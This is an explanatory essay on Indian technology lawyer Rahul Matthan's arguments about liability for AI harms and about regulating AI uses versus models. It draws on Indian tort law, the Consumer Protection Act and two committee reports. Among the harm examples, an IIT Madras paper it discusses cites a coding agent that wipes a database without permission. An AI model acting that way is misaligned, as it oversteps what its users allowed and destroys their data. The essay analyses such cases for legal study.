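# Rahul Matthan on liability for AI harms and regulating AI by its uses

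## Who Rahul Matthan is and how Indian law assigns responsibility for AI harm

Rahul Matthan is an Indian technology lawyer and newspaper columnist who sat on two of the official committees that shaped India's approach to artificial intelligence. He argues that the law should regulate what people use AI for, not the models themselves. He also argues that the people or companies that build AI systems should be liable for most harms only if they fail to correct a repeated fault after someone tells them about it.

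Chambers, a directory of lawyers, lists Matthan as a founding partner of the law firm Trilegal and the author of Ex Machina, a weekly column in the business newspaper Mint. He leads the firm's technology practice. According to Trilegal's profile, he has worked for telecom companies and for internet and data service providers, businesses with some stake in liability rules. His latest book, *The Third Way*, is about India's approach to governing data.

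His committee work is more recent. The Future of Privacy Forum's profile *Rahul Matthan* lists several government panels, including one on AI strategy in healthcare, but two matter most here. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, set up the first in December 2024 to write a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI) for the financial sector. The bank published the committee's report on 13 August 2025. According to its press release, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical...* (2025), the report contains seven principles, which the committee called sutras, and 26 recommendations, one of which deals with liability.

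The second committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which released them on 5 November 2025. S.S. Rana & Co.'s *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) names the members, who came from the ministry, the government think tank NITI Aayog, Microsoft Research India and elsewhere. A week after the release, Matthan (2025) wrote in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the committee had unanimously adopted the seven FREE-AI principles with slight changes. He also stressed that the document contains recommendations, which the government may or may not carry out. Both committees' texts are joint work, so they are not safe evidence of Matthan's own views, which are in his columns.

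Matthan makes his main claims in two pieces. *A new AI law*, which Mint printed in December 2024 under the headline *We may not need a new law to shield us from AI harms*, argues that existing statutes already cover nearly every harm people attribute to AI. For example, impersonation is an offence whether the impersonator uses a voice model or their own voice. *AI Liability* argues that because AI systems are probabilistic, they will sometimes produce harmful outputs however well their developers build them, so the law should not hold developers liable for one-off incidents. Under his proposal, if a system consistently produces harmful outputs, those responsible for it would be notified and given a chance to change how it performs, and would become liable if they did not. He allows one exception, a stricter rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

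### A missed tumour

How large a change this would be depends on current Indian law. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that reads chest scans. The tool marks one patient's scan as clear, and the doctor accepts the result and sends the patient home. Eight months later, a second scan shows a tumour, which has by then spread. A specialist who rechecks the first scan finds the tumour there too.

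Three parties could plausibly answer for this: the developer who built the tool, the hospital that put it to use (the deployer), and the doctor (the user), who had the scan on the screen and could have looked harder. In practice, more parties are often involved. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, a survey by Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, adds the suppliers of training data and computing power, and the companies that host or distribute the system. The developer may also have built the tool on a general model that another company made without hospitals in mind.

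The patient has no contract with most of these people, but can still turn to tort law, which lets someone who has been wrongfully harmed claim compensation without a contract. In India this is mostly judge-made law. Menon and colleagues, whose study covers statutes and leaves tort-based models aside, write that a claimant ordinarily has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was actual harm. They give the example of a driver who texts at the wheel, runs a red light and breaks another driver's arm, a case in which a bystander could see all four elements.

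In the tumour example, it is easy to show harm and the duty that the hospital and doctor owe the patient, but harder to show breach and causation.

Breach is hard to prove because a missed tumour does not by itself show that anyone was careless. If the tool finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a good radiologist working alone finds 90, the tool does better but still misses five. Any one miss could be an error that even a well-made tool would make, or it could come from something the developer should have caught, such as a training set with too few scans from older machines. The patient cannot tell which, and a lawyer would need the training data, test results and logs to find out, all of which the developer holds. Menon and colleagues point out that the Consumer Protection Act 2019 does not oblige developers or deployers to keep detailed operational records. The patient may also have to pay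 for an expert just to start a claim.

The patient must also prove causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened "but for" the breach. Here that means showing both that a more careful developer would have produced a tool that caught this tumour and that catching it eight months earlier would have changed the outcome. Even an engineer with full access may be unable to establish the first point, since developers themselves often cannot trace how an input led to an output. If the developer has updated the system since the first scan, it may no longer behave as it did that day. The second point is a familiar issue in medical cases and has nothing to do with AI.

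The doctor's role also complicates liability. The developer can argue that the doctor was supposed to check, while the doctor can reply that the hospital bought the tool so that doctors would not have to. The hospital may say that it relied on the developer's accuracy figures. These are all fair points, but a court that accepts all of them leaves the patient without compensation. Indian statutes give courts little help in dividing the blame. Menon and colleagues found no structured rule for doing so in any of the laws they reviewed, though contract and tort law both allow joint liability in principle.

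### Three ways to decide who pays

Negligence, the default in tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The doctor's conduct is the easiest to judge, because Indian courts measure doctors against an ordinary competent practitioner, and another radiologist can testify about whether such a person would have looked beyond the tool's answer. But that standard predates these tools, and courts will have to work out whether a competent doctor in 2026 double-checks the software or is careless to overrule it. The hospital could be negligent for buying a tool without trying it on its own patients, or for ignoring earlier complaints, and it is generally liable for its employees' negligence as well. To show that the developer was negligent, the patient would have to prove poor design, testing or warnings, and would face the evidence problem just described.

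The patient's best target is probably the hospital, as two Supreme Court decisions under the older Consumer Protection Act of 1986 suggest. In *Spring Meadows Hospital v. Harjol Ahluwalia* (1998), an unqualified nurse wrongly gave a child an injection that left the child in a permanent vegetative state. The court found the nurse and the resident doctor negligent and held the hospital liable. In *Savita Garg v. National Heart Institute* (2004), it went further and required the hospital, once it had admitted a patient, to prove that it had taken due care. Menon and colleagues are uneasy about these cases, which in their view attach liability to the most visible institution instead of insisting on strict proof of fault. But the rulings would help the patient with the tumour, because the family would not need to find out which person or program failed. Neither case involved software, though,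 and a hospital that could show sensible procurement and supervision might meet its burden of proof. That would leave the developer as the only defendant, and the family would face the same evidence problem as before.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm caused by a thing or activity for which the law makes the defendant responsible, however careful the defendant was. In the example, pure strict liability would make the developer pay for all five missed tumours in the hundred, including those that no available method would have found. The developer would then build the compensation into its price, and hospitals would in effect insure their patients by buying the program. Indian law has a few rules of this kind. The Motor Vehicles Act 1988 gives accident victims compensation without proof of fault, and in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987), a case about a gas leak, the Supreme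 Court imposed absolute liability on enterprises that carry on hazardous activities. A program that reads scans is very different from a chemical plant, so a patient who asked an Indian court to extend absolute liability to it would be asking for new law.

Product liability falls between the two. The claimant must show that the product was defective, but not that anyone behaved badly. Two American legal scholars draw opposite lessons for AI. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours this approach because it focuses on defects and does not require examining developers' often opaque practices. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, wants attention on those practices and on the people who design, test and maintain the systems. Sharkey's approach looks easier for the tumour patient, at least on paper, because testing the tool is easier than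 reconstructing the decisions its developer made two years earlier.

India put product liability into statute with the Consumer Protection Act 2019. The definition in Section 2(34), which LiveLaw's *Product Liability Under Consumer Protection Act, 2019* quotes, covers compensation for harm that a defective product or a deficient related service causes to a consumer. Section 84, in the text that lawx.in reproduces, makes a manufacturer liable on any of five grounds:

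- a manufacturing defect
- a defective design
- a deviation from manufacturing specifications
- a failure to conform to an express warranty
- a lack of adequate instructions for correct use, or of warnings about incorrect use

Lawyers often describe this as strict liability, as do Menon and colleagues, but the wording is a little narrower. Section 84(2) is the only clause that expressly rules out lack of negligence as a defence, and it applies to a manufacturer who "was not negligent or fraudulent in making the express warranty of a product". If the developer had promised the hospital 95 per cent accuracy and the tool achieved only 80, the developer could not defend itself by showing that it honestly believed the figure. The other grounds are strict only by implication, because they list defects without mentioning whether the manufacturer took care.

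So the patient would have to find a defect. A single miss by a tool that performs as specified would be hard to call a defect. The patient would have a stronger case if the design did badly on scans from older machines, or if the manual failed to warn doctors about small tumours near the heart. The Act defines a defect as a shortfall from a standard that some law or contract requires. That definition is easier to apply to a medical tool than to most AI, because India regulates diagnostic software as a medical device under the Medical Device Rules 2017, which require registration and compliance with safety and performance standards. Section 83 still requires that the harm arise "on account of a defective product", so the patient must link the defect to the missed tumour. The claim also depends on software counting as a "product" under the Act, which no court has settled.

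Section 85 covers a "product service provider", whom Conventus Law describes as someone providing a service for a product, such as maintenance or repair. A company that hosts and updates the tool might fit. It would be liable for a service that was, in the wording TaxTMI gives, "faulty or imperfect or deficient or inadequate", or for negligence or knowingly withholding information. A distributor could be liable under Section 86 for modifying the tool, giving its own warranty or failing to take reasonable care. The hospital sells treatment, not upkeep of the software, so the natural complaint against it is deficient medical service. The doctor made no product, so negligence law applies.

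Under each of these rules, the first patient has at least an arguable claim against the developer. Matthan's proposal would remove that claim unless someone had already reported the fault, and would leave open who, if anyone, should compensate the patient instead.

### The IT Act and the absence of an AI statute

The Information Technology Act 2000 (the IT Act) is India's general law on electronic records and computer misuse. It provides compensation for damage to computer systems and punishes offences such as hacking and identity theft. It also governs intermediaries, meaning anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record for another person, or provides a service for that record. Section 79 gives intermediaries a conditional immunity for other people's content, known as safe harbour. The Act contains no provisions on AI or algorithmic decisions, as Outlook India's *India's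 AI Legal Crisis* (2026) notes, so it offers little help to a patient whose scan an AI system misread.

No other statute deals with AI in general either. The closest are amended rules under the IT Act, in force since 20 February 2026, that bind intermediaries handling deepfakes and other realistic AI-generated media. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* describes them as the country's first binding obligations specific to AI.

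Until recently the government agreed with Matthan that existing law was enough. In December 2025 it told the upper house of Parliament that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage. By July 2026 the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) recorded his announcement that drafting would begin. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warrant a law, but he did not explain why his position had changed, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*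 (2026) noted. The consultation paper is late, and the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December. India still has no general AI statute, so a patient harmed by AI today would have to rely on tort and the Consumer Protection Act.

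## The case for regulating uses of AI instead of models

Matthan did not always believe that existing law could cope with AI. In May 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of the Horse*, he discussed a 1996 lecture in which the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that cyberspace needed no law of its own, any more than horses did. Courts had decided many cases about horse sales and people kicked by horses, but nobody had to collect them into a "Law of the Horse", because the general law of property, torts and commercial transactions was enough.

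An Indian government task force had just recommended that the legal provisions for users of AI apply equally to autonomous machines. Matthan doubted this and gave the example of a driverless car. The law holds the person in control liable for an accident. When the car drives itself, nobody inside is in control, and because the car is not a legal person either, the victim "will have no one to sue". Holding the programmer liable would not help much, since the best systems are black boxes and nobody can trace a crash to a line of code. Matthan concluded that AI might justify a "Law of the Horse", a separate body of law for one subject.

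Even then he wanted the rules to vary with the use. He wrote that nobody needs to know how a program detected a cancer early if it was right, but that a program used to advise on criminal sentences should be explainable, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate.

By December 2024 Matthan had come to agree with Easterbrook. In his Mint column *A new AI law*, he recommends Easterbrook's lecture to people who write about AI regulation. The column discusses impersonation and the use of AI to set castes or religious communities against each other, which is a crime under Section 196 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, whatever technology is used. He argues that existing law also covers misleading advertising, election interference, forgery and bias. He wants the state to train regulators and investigators, including in forensic methods for detecting AI. The only legislative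 change he asks for is a copyright exemption for training models, like those in Japan and Europe, which would help developers.

The later column mentions the earlier one but does not explain the change of mind. The change may be partly because the two columns address different harms. The 2018 column is about a machine that hurts someone with no person in control. In nearly every example in the 2024 column, a person does wrong using AI as a tool, and criminal law handles such cases reasonably well because it considers what the person did and intended. Bias is the exception, since a lender can discriminate through a model without meaning to. The 2024 column therefore makes a good case that India needs no special offence of AI forgery, but it does not solve the driverless car problem. The patient with the missed tumour is also much closer to the crash victim than to the victim of a forger.

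### Matthan's reasons

Between those two columns, his main worry also shifted from victims having nobody to sue to developers facing too much liability. In *Pro-Innovation Regulation*, a 2023 column for Mint, he warned that developers would have to stop work if the law held them personally liable for behaviour they had not foreseen.

That column compares the rules that other governments were then proposing. The American blueprint for an AI bill of rights required little of companies, while the European Commission's draft AI Act required repeated risk evaluation, error-free training data and audit trails, with fines of up to 6 per cent of global turnover. Matthan objected that both addressed known faults, such as discrimination learned from human data. Generative AI behaves in ways its developers never intended, so a law written around known faults will miss new ones.

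Matthan preferred the British plan. The government would publish general principles without putting them into statute, and existing regulators would apply them in their own fields. They know the context, and he thought they could spot a harm and correct it before it spread. For example, a medical regulator can judge whether a tool that misses some tumours is still better than the doctors available. A banking regulator couldn't judge that, but it knows how a wrongly refused loan affects a family.

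Matthan's criticism of the European draft is only partly fair. By his own account, the draft would have made companies keep evaluating risks, and in doing so they may well find faults that no legislator had imagined. Its heaviest duties fell on "high risk" systems, a category that depends largely on use, so it was not mainly a law about models. His objection in 2023 was to a single statute full of detailed procedures.

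Matthan developed that objection in *Engineering for Outcomes*, which Mint printed on 10 December 2025 under the headline *Artificial data scarcity*. He argues that rules should specify the required result and leave the method open, because prescriptive rules become fixed before the technology they regulate does. He uses India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 as a counter-example. Lawyers praised the Act for relying on principles, but two of those principles prescribe conduct by requiring organisations to collect as little personal data as possible and delete it soon after use. Companies get round both requirements by asking for very broad consent, while the limits on data reduce the benefits of AI systems, which improve with more of it. Matthan would instead hold organisations accountable for the harms they cause and have the law assess in real time what their algorithms do.

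Real-time assessment works best for harms that someone can see and put right. If a hospital leaks a patient's records, compensation does not make them private again, and a rule requiring the hospital to delete them earlier would have done more good. It also needs some process rules of its own, because a company would have to keep logs and let a regulator read them.

The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) describes how early railway authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. This supports Matthan's point that early rules can address the wrong danger. But a boiler can explode whatever the train is carrying, so rules about the uses of trains would not have addressed that danger either.

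Matthan makes the argument most specific to India in *The Report on AI Regulation*, a January 2025 response to the IT ministry's draft report on AI governance. He writes that rich countries use AI to make an already well-functioning society more efficient, and can forgo some of the benefit if the risk looks too high. India could use it to reach people whom existing services overlook. "For us," he writes, "AI is not a luxury. It is a necessity." He therefore argues that India should accept more risk than the Global North does.

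This argument has considerable merit. Without a diagnostic tool, a city hospital may still have a radiologist who is nearly as accurate, while a district without a radiologist may have nobody to read the scan. But the people who gain most from the tool are also the least able to hire a lawyer when it fails. The argument also doesn't show that India should avoid rules on models. Duties on the few, mostly foreign, companies that build the largest models would not directly cost a rural clinic anything, though those companies might raise their prices or keep their best models out of India.

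### What the Guidelines adopted

Ten months later the drafting committee, which included Matthan, took much the same position. According to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, India's general approach is to govern the applications of AI by empowering sectoral regulators, "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". The Reserve Bank would lead in finance, for example, and a new AI Governance Group would coordinate policy among the regulators. The committee told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. It preferred voluntary measures, some of which could become binding as the industry matured.

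The committee also decided against a separate AI law, but only "at this stage" and "given the current assessment of risks". It instead proposed a graded liability system and targeted amendments on copyright and on how the IT Act classifies AI companies. Its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks. The policy clearly overlaps with Matthan's columns, but he may not be its source, since the committee surveyed Britain and Singapore, which already had sector-based approaches.

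One of the committee's examples concerns prenatal sex determination, which India prohibits because some families have used it to abort girls. The committee wants the government to review the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, because people could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images to learn the sex of a foetus. It gives only the outline, but a case might go like this:

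1. A pregnant woman has an ordinary ultrasound to check the health of the foetus. The scan is lawful, and the clinic does not reveal the sex.
2. A relative uploads a saved image to an AI service that reads scans, and the service gives the sex.
3. The family now has the information that the Act is meant to keep from them, although nobody at the clinic has told them.
4. A court would have to decide whether an Act written with clinics and their equipment in mind also covers the relative, the company that runs the service, and the developer of the model.
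5. If the answer is unclear, Parliament amends that one Act, for instance to forbid anyone to offer sex determination from a scan by any means. The health authorities that already police clinics enforce the change.

Doctors could still use the same model to look for heart defects. Regulating use works best in cases like this, where a capability is useful in one setting and harmful in another, because a rule can allow the first use and ban the second. Enforcement is harder, since inspectors can visit a clinic but not everyone with a phone and a saved image. It might be much cheaper to require the developer to make the model refuse requests for the banned use, which would be a model-level rule.

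The committee's judgement about a separate law was provisional, and officials have since revised it. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry raised the idea of a new law in July 2026. He said that new rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI but might not be enough for newer threats, as Kumar reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026).

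### The case for rules on models

Rules on use address some harms late. Vidushi Marda, an Indian lawyer who works on AI and human rights, argued in 2021 that some harms originate while a system is being developed. Suppose a developer trains a credit model on past loans from which banks had largely excluded women, and twenty lenders adopt it. The banking regulator can investigate all twenty, but none of them chose the training data and perhaps none can change it. Requiring the developer to test the model for bias before selling it would have dealt with the problem in one place.

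Other dangers do not depend on any intended use. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, and criminals do not register with sector regulators. Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* describes how models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised such fears in 2026 and pushed governments towards checks before release, including a screening order from President Trump. Encryption is an even harder case, because banks, hospitals and telecom companies all rely on it and no single sector regulator is responsible for it. Hindustan Times linked the delay to India's consultation paper with global concerns over AI and encryption.

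Some of the risk may also arise before anyone outside the company uses the model. *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion piece, points to AI that has begun building the next generation of AI, a process that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits has started at his company. A regulator that waits for a hospital or bank to deploy a system would never see this.

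Amodei's proposals go furthest on this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, though he opposes a general pause. Anthropic might benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

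Members of the US Congress have proposed similar ideas. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

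A version of this argument appeared in India in January 2024, when the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council proposed treating AI as a complex adaptive system, like a stock market, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that nobody planned. Matthan summarised the council's paper a month later in *CAS Regulations for AI*. The council wanted partitions to keep AI systems out of hazardous areas, manual overrides, explainable decisions, a way to identify who was responsible for each unintended result, and a specialist regulator that could change the rules quickly.

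He thought the partitions had come too late, because developers already build AI from shared modules. Engineers could still isolate weapons or power grids, but they would have to build those systems from scratch and lose much of the benefit of existing work. He also doubted that human overseers could keep up with machines. He wrote that companies now connect one another's AI services so freely that it may already be impossible to attribute an outcome to a single person or company.

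That last point is a problem for his own position, because tort and consumer claims need a defendant, or several whose shares of responsibility a court can work out. If nobody can trace responsibility, existing law will often fail the victim, which is more or less what he said about driverless cars in 2018.

Matthan did agree with the council about the regulator, and supported a dedicated expert body with power to issue directions and amend regulations. Such a body would normally need a statute. By January 2025 he was endorsing something weaker, a committee to coordinate across ministries, with a technical secretariat. His reason was that a misleading advertising technique that appears in finance will soon turn up in other sectors.

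*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) calls for an Indian statute that borrows the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. The EU design depends heavily on use, so this is not really an argument for model-level rules. But it does show that relying on sector regulators leaves a gap in oversight of the government. The Reserve Bank can discipline a lender, but it has no authority over a police force that uses face recognition.

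### Testing whether existing law is enough

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines, later tested their central premise in a working paper with three co-authors. *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, published through the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, examines the Consumer Protection Act 2019, one of the laws on which the Guidelines rely. ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) gives a detailed account.

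To compare the Act's wording with the ways AI goes wrong, the paper matched different kinds of harm to grounds for a claim. These harms included a chatbot that encourages self-harm, another that misstates a refund policy, and a coding agent that wipes a database without permission. The paper then compared three roles from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (developer, deployer and user) with the Act's manufacturers, sellers and service providers.

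As written, the Act applied well to AI. Its definitions of harm and deficiency were, according to the paper, "technology-agnostic and wide enough to cover AI-related incidents". A model developer or data supplier could count as a manufacturer. A company that fine-tunes a model could be a seller or service provider, and one that uses a model to serve customers would be a service provider.

The Act is hard to use in AI cases. Proving that a defect caused the harm is difficult, and research cited in the paper treats AI hallucinations (confident false statements) as a feature of the design. If so, a consumer authority may need to examine the design as well as the incident. The Act also assumes that each company has a distinct role, whereas in AI "responsibility is fragmented and overlapping". Enforcement agencies lack staff and technical skill, and few consumers know their rights. The paper gives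 these last two problems as reasons why no AI-related consumer case has reached an Indian court.

They conclude that the Act "seems adequate" for AI systems that deal with consumers. This claim is narrower than the one in the Guidelines, and the evidence for it is the wording of a statute that no court has yet applied to AI. The Act also has limited use for businesses because its definition of a consumer generally excludes people who buy for commercial purposes. A company whose coding agent deleted its database would probably have to rely on its contract.

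The paper also discusses a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for a young woman's depression and anxiety. Her lawyers had argued that features such as autoplay made the platforms defective products, and the jury assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to Google. The paper cautions that American law differs from India's. Still, the case slightly supports Matthan's argument, because a court examined how companies had designed their systems and divided the blame without any special AI statute.

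### What Matthan could reply

Matthan could fairly say that a new AI Act would not close most of these gaps. Even if the developer were licensed, the tumour patient would not know why the tool missed the tumour, and consumer forums would still have too few people who understand software. A duty to keep records and a rule for dividing blame would help, but Parliament could add both to the Consumer Protection Act. Matthan has called for better-trained regulators since 2024, and the IIT Madras researchers want the government's AI Safety Institute to build consumer forums' technical capacity.

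He could also argue that rules on use indirectly affect developers. If the Reserve Bank barred lenders from using credit models untested for bias against women, a developer that wanted to sell to Indian banks would have to run the tests. That is plausible for banks, which have money and a strong regulator. But a small clinic that rents access to a foreign model has far less bargaining power, and no regulator supervises someone who downloads a model to attack a power grid.

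Matthan needs some kind of model-level rule for that attacker. He already accepts a stricter rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and could extend it to cyberattacks without giving up the rest of his position. Developers of the most capable models would then have a few duties, and sector regulators would handle everything else. India could hardly test these models alone, since companies train most of them abroad. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, seemed to recognise this in October 2026 when he urged the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes.

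It is hard to decide which dangers belong on the list. In 2023, Matthan objected to the European draft on the grounds that AI develops abilities nobody foresaw. If he is right, no legislature can name all the dangerous abilities in advance, and someone will have to test each powerful new model before release to find out what it can do.

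## Holding developers liable only after notice and failure to correct

Matthan's second main claim is about who should be liable for the faults that even good testing will miss. He made it in *AI Liability*, which Mint printed on 27 November 2024 under the headline *Our legislative frameworks must adapt to the rise of AI*.

Matthan starts from the way a language model builds an answer, by predicting one suitable word after another. The result is only the most likely response, so it will sometimes be wrong. He believes developers will never eliminate hallucinations entirely, and he doesn't think they should try, because the unconventional connections behind some errors also make the systems useful.

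Matthan describes the law as binary, in that it defines what people may do and holds them liable if they do anything else. A factory owner can comply by making sure the machinery does only what the law permits, but a developer cannot promise this of a model because nobody knows in advance how it will respond to every prompt. Developers can restrict a model through further training and standing instructions, but he argues that each restriction takes away some of the model's benefit.

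He therefore proposes a rule with four steps:

1. If a harmful output is a one-off, the developer gets a pass.
2. If the system "consistently generates harmful outputs", someone notifies the people responsible for it.
3. Those people get a chance to change how the system performs.
4. If they fail to do so, they are liable for the consequences.

Matthan calls this "a radically different approach to liability", but he leaves much of it unspecified. The initial protection from liability is for developers, while the notice goes to "the persons responsible for that system", who might include a hospital or a bank. He does not say how many harmful outputs make a pattern, or how long a correction may take.

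### How negligence law treats uncertain risks

Some law does work as Matthan describes. In *Learning from Failure*, a column from early 2024, he recounts that after Google's Gemini model gave an answer about the ideologies of Indian politicians, the government announced that the output violated Indian law and that Google could not escape liability by calling the technology experimental. If one bad sentence is a violation, no developer of a language model can fully comply. Gemini also illustrates his point about restrictions, because it compensated so heavily for the racial inaccuracies of earlier models that some of its images were absurd or offensive.

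Under negligence law, by contrast, a defendant who took reasonable care is not liable, however bad the harm. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in 1947. A defendant who omits a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose it costs ₹100,000 to check a chatbot's answers about loan charges, and without the check there is a 20 per cent chance of an error that costs customers ₹1 million. The expected loss is ₹200,000, so skipping the check is careless. If the check cost ₹300,000, skipping it would be reasonable. Indian courts need not use this formula and rarely have such exact figures, but they can weigh the cost of the check, the chance of an error and the size of the loss.

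A developer that took every reasonable precaution therefore already has a defence. Matthan's proposal mainly helps developers that were careless but have caused only one known incident. The probabilistic nature of AI is a weak reason to protect them, because they could have avoided a fault that a simple check would have found. Some restrictions also remove no creativity that customers value. For example, a lender could have its chatbot copy charges from a table instead of composing them.

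Matthan could reply that a careful start-up may still spend years proving its care in court, and that a clear exemption would spare it the expense. That is a real advantage, but his rule is harsher than negligence in one respect, because a developer that is notified of a fault, tries hard to fix it and fails still seems to be liable.

### What the two committees recommended

The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) includes three points that Matthan had already made in his column: legal liability is typically binary, AI systems are probabilistic, and punishing every mistake might lead developers to constrain AI too much. Matthan was one of the committee's eight members, but the similarity does not establish who drafted the passage.

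The committee reached a different result on compensation. It wrote that "customer protection is non-negotiable", so a bank or other regulated lender must fully compensate customers for their losses. It softened only supervisory action, such as regulatory penalties. Under Recommendation 8, the supervisor would not automatically take full action over a lender's first failure if the lender had followed safeguards such as incident reporting, independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and would give it a reasonable chance to correct the fault. A lender would lose this leniency for repeated breaches, gross negligence or failure to fix a known problem.

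A lender would thus get a second chance only if it had taken precautions, whereas Matthan sets no such condition for developers in his column. The committee also wrote that lenders must remain liable for what their autonomous AI systems do, as they are for other operational risks.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* were more guarded. They favoured graded liability, under which a party's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk anticipated and the diligence it has shown. They accepted that AI can cause harm despite reasonable precautions and noted the Reserve Bank committee's tolerance of first failures. They left enforcement strategy to sector regulators but stressed that "rule of law is paramount" and that enforcement should focus on preventing harm.

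Graded liability is so far a list of factors without set weights, so a court could not use it to decide a case. A careful developer of a risky medical tool might owe more or less than a careless developer of a harmless one, depending on how much each factor counts. The committee did propose one limited exemption, which would give companies reasonable legal immunities in regulatory sandboxes (controlled trials) if they published what they had tested and what risks they had seen.

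### A chatbot that misquotes a loan charge

Suppose a lender puts a developer's chatbot on its website. The chatbot tells a customer that she can repay her loan early without a charge, and she loses ₹50,000 when she does. She complains, but the lender does nothing. Over the next month the same answer costs 20 more customers ₹50,000 each, or ₹1 million in total. Leaving aside claims under the loan contract and consumer law, the four rules would work as follows:

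| Rule | First customer | Next 20 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The lender or developer pays if she proves carelessness. Otherwise she bears the loss. | The lender very probably pays, because it ignored a warning. The developer pays if it was careless too. |
| Strict liability | Whichever company the law makes strictly liable pays. | The same company pays. |
| Matthan's column | The developer does not pay, and Matthan names nobody else. | Those responsible pay for harm after they have had notice and failed to correct the fault. |
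| Recommendation 8 | The lender pays. Its supervisor may be lenient if safeguards were in place. | The lender pays and may face penalties. |

The first customer's negligence claim has some chance of success. *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. That defence is close to Matthan's premise that an AI system's answer is only the most likely one.

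Who recovers under Matthan's rule depends on details he left out. He does not say who should compensate the first customer, so she may have to absorb the loss. Her complaint might not count as notice, because notice comes only after consistent harm. If the pattern becomes clear with the fifth customer and the deadline for a correction passes after the twelfth, the last nine customers can recover ₹450,000, but the first twelve bear ₹600,000 between them unless the developer is also liable to earlier victims.

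Under Recommendation 8, the lender would pay all 21 customers a total of ₹1.05 million. It could then try to recover the money from the developer if it had negotiated a contract that allowed this. The customers would not have to wait for the two companies to settle the matter.

### Incentives to test before release

A developer that pays nothing for the first harm has less reason to look for faults before release. *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI*, a 2026 opinion piece in Hindustan Times, presents liability like that in other industries as the best answer to the expense of overseeing AI. Its point about expense is a good one, because a developer can usually test its own system more cheaply than a regulator or a customer can. Matthan's proposal could also excuse a developer many times, since a model with 50 separate faults might be excused once for each.

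Matthan answers that inventions improve only when real people use them in ways their inventors never imagined. He wants entrepreneurs to be free to make some mistakes without fearing the consequences. His argument is persuasive for faults that only wide use can reveal, but a developer could find a wrong loan charge in an afternoon. Developers also want to protect their reputations and keep their business customers, although a borrower who loses ₹50,000 has little influence over either.

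One solution would be to give the exemption only to developers that had tested properly. The Reserve Bank committee took this approach with lenders. It wanted them to red-team medium-risk and high-risk systems at least every six months, including customer-facing chatbots, which it suggested classing as medium-risk. But an exemption that depends on proper testing is close to ordinary negligence law.

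The European Union has chosen a rule much less favourable to developers. According to Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?*, it revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to cover software and AI systems. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As with other product liability rules, a claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness, and a first incident is not exempt.

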